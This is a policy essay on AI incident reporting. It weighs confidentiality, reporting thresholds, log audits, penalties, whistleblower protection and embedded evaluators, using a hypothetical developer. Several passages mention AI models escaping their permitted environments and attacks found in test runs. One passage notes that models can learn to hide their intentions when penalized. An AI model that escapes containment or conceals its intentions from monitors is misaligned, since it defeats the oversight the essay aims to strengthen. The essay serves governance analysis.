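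A company can make the same cost comparison for each sentence of its report. Suppose Larch AI had a harmless escape in March, before the one that reached the hospital. Mentioning it could add $2 million to the expected cost of lawsuits, because it would show that the company had a warning. If no question asks about earlier events, leaving it out costs almost nothing. A company willing to report an incident may therefore be unwilling to explain it. A direct question about near misses helps because a false answer is riskier for the company than an omission.

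### The argument over confidentiality

Supporters of confidential reporting want governments to receive details that companies would never publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that confidentiality can protect companies' proprietary information and proposes combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, recommends hiding reporters' identities so that they don't fear retaliation or damage to their reputations.

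Confidentiality is easiest to justify when other companies share the cause of an incident. For example, a developer might discover that a contractor's test software has an open path to the internet. Publishing the flaw before anyone fixes it would let attackers use it, but reporting it in confidence would let a regulator warn every developer that uses the software. A regulator might have warned Irregular's other clients this way in July 2026.

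Critics can answer that secrecy prevents everyone else from checking the company or the regulator. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a House of Commons committee's request for the unredacted version of METR's report on how AI was accelerating the company's research (White, 2026). White wrote that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but even elected legislators could not see the omitted evidence.

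A duty to report incidents confidentially might also replace some voluntary publication. After the July break-in, outsiders compared accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR and learned what OpenAI's first announcement had omitted. In a future case, a developer could send Cal OES a "short and plain statement" and tell journalists that it had met its legal obligations. SB 53 allows companies to publish more but doesn't reward them for doing so.

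The critics' case is stronger in California, where no inspectors check the reports, than it would be for select agents. A regulator could satisfy both sides by keeping the flaw and the contractor's name secret while publishing the date, the type of incident and whether it harmed anyone, though with so few developers, readers might guess which one reported it.

### Thresholds, protection and a separate recipient

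A lower threshold would give developers less room to read the rule narrowly. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that an adequate system would count incidents that developers contained as well as those they didn't, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists coverage of near misses as one criterion for judging reporting systems. If developers had to report every model that left its permitted environment, they couldn't avoid reporting by arguing about how much harm the model did. Reports would also be less of an admission, because every developer would file them routinely.

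With full reporting, serious cases could get lost among trivial ones, as they could when CDC put nearly every release in a single risk category. The developer with the best monitoring would also look the least safe. A regulator could ask for full reports only on incidents that reached outsiders, and for quarterly counts of the rest. But the developer would decide which incidents went in the counts, and might interpret that boundary as narrowly as the old one.

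Protection for prompt reports lowers *R*, the other side of the comparison. The model in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is a set of rules that can reduce an organization's penalties or give it immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Such rules could encourage a developer to look for incidents as well as report them.

A reckless company could abuse such a rule by running dangerous tests and reporting quickly whenever one went wrong. If the rule also blocked lawsuits, the victims would bear the losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases from protection, which limits the abuse but also removes protection where companies fear lawsuits most. A narrower rule would stop people from using the report itself as evidence, but the injured patient could still prove the case with hospital records. In the example,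 this narrower protection is enough to make Larch AI report, but only because the invented saving is so large.

A third option is to send reports to an agency that can't punish the reporter, as American aviation does with NASA. Companies might then explain causes more freely. But suppose a developer tells this agency that a model has escaped twice and that testing will resume on Monday. The agency couldn't stop the test itself, and if it had to keep the report from the enforcer, it couldn't ask the enforcer to stop it either. It would need an exception for imminent danger, and companies would be most guarded about incidents that might fall under that exception.

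### Audits and penalties

Audits of logs would raise *q* even for incidents that never reached outsiders. An auditor could read randomly chosen test runs and check whether the developer had reported any escapes in them. But the incidents are rare. Anthropic's first search found attacks in about one in 23,500 test runs. At that rate, an auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have a 4 percent chance of finding at least one attack, and would need to read about 70,000 for a 95 percent chance.

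Software can search that many runs, but it misses things, and the developer decides what to log. Auditing alerts would probably be more efficient. An auditor who asked what staff had done about each serious alert at OpenAI might have learned about the trouble in June, although this would not reveal attacks that triggered no alert. Anyone reading the logs would also see valuable information about training and testing, so developers would want strict limits on what auditors could copy.

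Penalties for silence are the most direct remedy, and the Larch AI example shows how large they might have to be when discovery is unlikely. Large penalties could also lead companies to find other ways to avoid reporting, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the idea by analogy to AI models, which can learn to hide their intentions when developers penalize the bad thoughts they express. A company could respond to heavy penalties by having lawyers approve every internal message about an incident, or by monitoring less, because a duty that begins with discovery doesn't apply to incidents that nobody discovers. LawAI's proposal to require reasonable detection procedures would make it harder to cut monitoring, though regulators and companies would argue about what is reasonable.

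Companies might need fewer penalties to make them report if they benefit from each other's reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work better for "common interest risks", which give companies a shared reason to report. For example, all airlines benefit when one of them warns about a confusing approach to an airport. An AI developer that warns about a faulty contractor mostly helps its competitors, though it could benefit from their warnings later. The industry might still benefit as a whole if fewer accidents meant less pressure for strict regulation.

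### Employees who report what the company doesn't

Every employee who knows about an incident adds to the chance that it will come out. Suppose 40 people at Larch AI know about the hospital, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 33 percent, well above the 20 percent at which reporting becomes cheaper than not reporting. If only five feel safe enough to speak, the chance falls to 5 percent.

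It therefore matters that SB 53 protects only some employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

If employees who report incidents had wider legal protection, a company that feared leaks could restrict information about incidents to a few trusted people, leaving fewer colleagues able to spot a repeated fault. Employees may also stay silent because they own shares in the company or hope to work elsewhere in a small industry, and the law can't remove those reasons. Incidents that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

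### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could notice incidents and check whether the company reported them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" and listed reporting incidents among their tasks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behavior, and outsiders can't learn about those by testing a model.

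Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving METR such access. Anthropic gave six METR staff members equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms.

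| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company may redact or ask to redact | Nonpublic information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
| Extra limit on publication | – | Information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
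| Can the evaluator say publicly how the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The METR column gives the redaction terms for its November review, and the last two rows for Apollo Research come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.)

These terms could prevent an evaluator from revealing an unreported incident. If an OpenAI engineer informally told Apollo's staff about one, Apollo couldn't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce couldn't publish any findings about an internal-only model, and the model behind most of the July attack was an internal research model. Transluce's complete findings would go to OpenAI's board committee on safety and security, which Transluce lists as the last resort for disagreements. Transluce's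 published terms don't mention regulators.

Critics also think OpenAI's evaluators will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

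Anthropic's arrangement has a better record so far, though a short one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. The terms were weaker for an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

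Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that better terms wouldn't solve the main problem. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators, work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. METR's November findings are some evidence that it will publish unwelcome conclusions anyway, but they can't show whether it would expose a concealed incident if doing so might end its access.

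A law could require developers to give evaluators access and allow the evaluators to report incidents to Cal OES without the developer's consent. Developers then couldn't end that access after an embarrassing report. But engineers who now talk freely to METR might see it as an inspector and tell it less.
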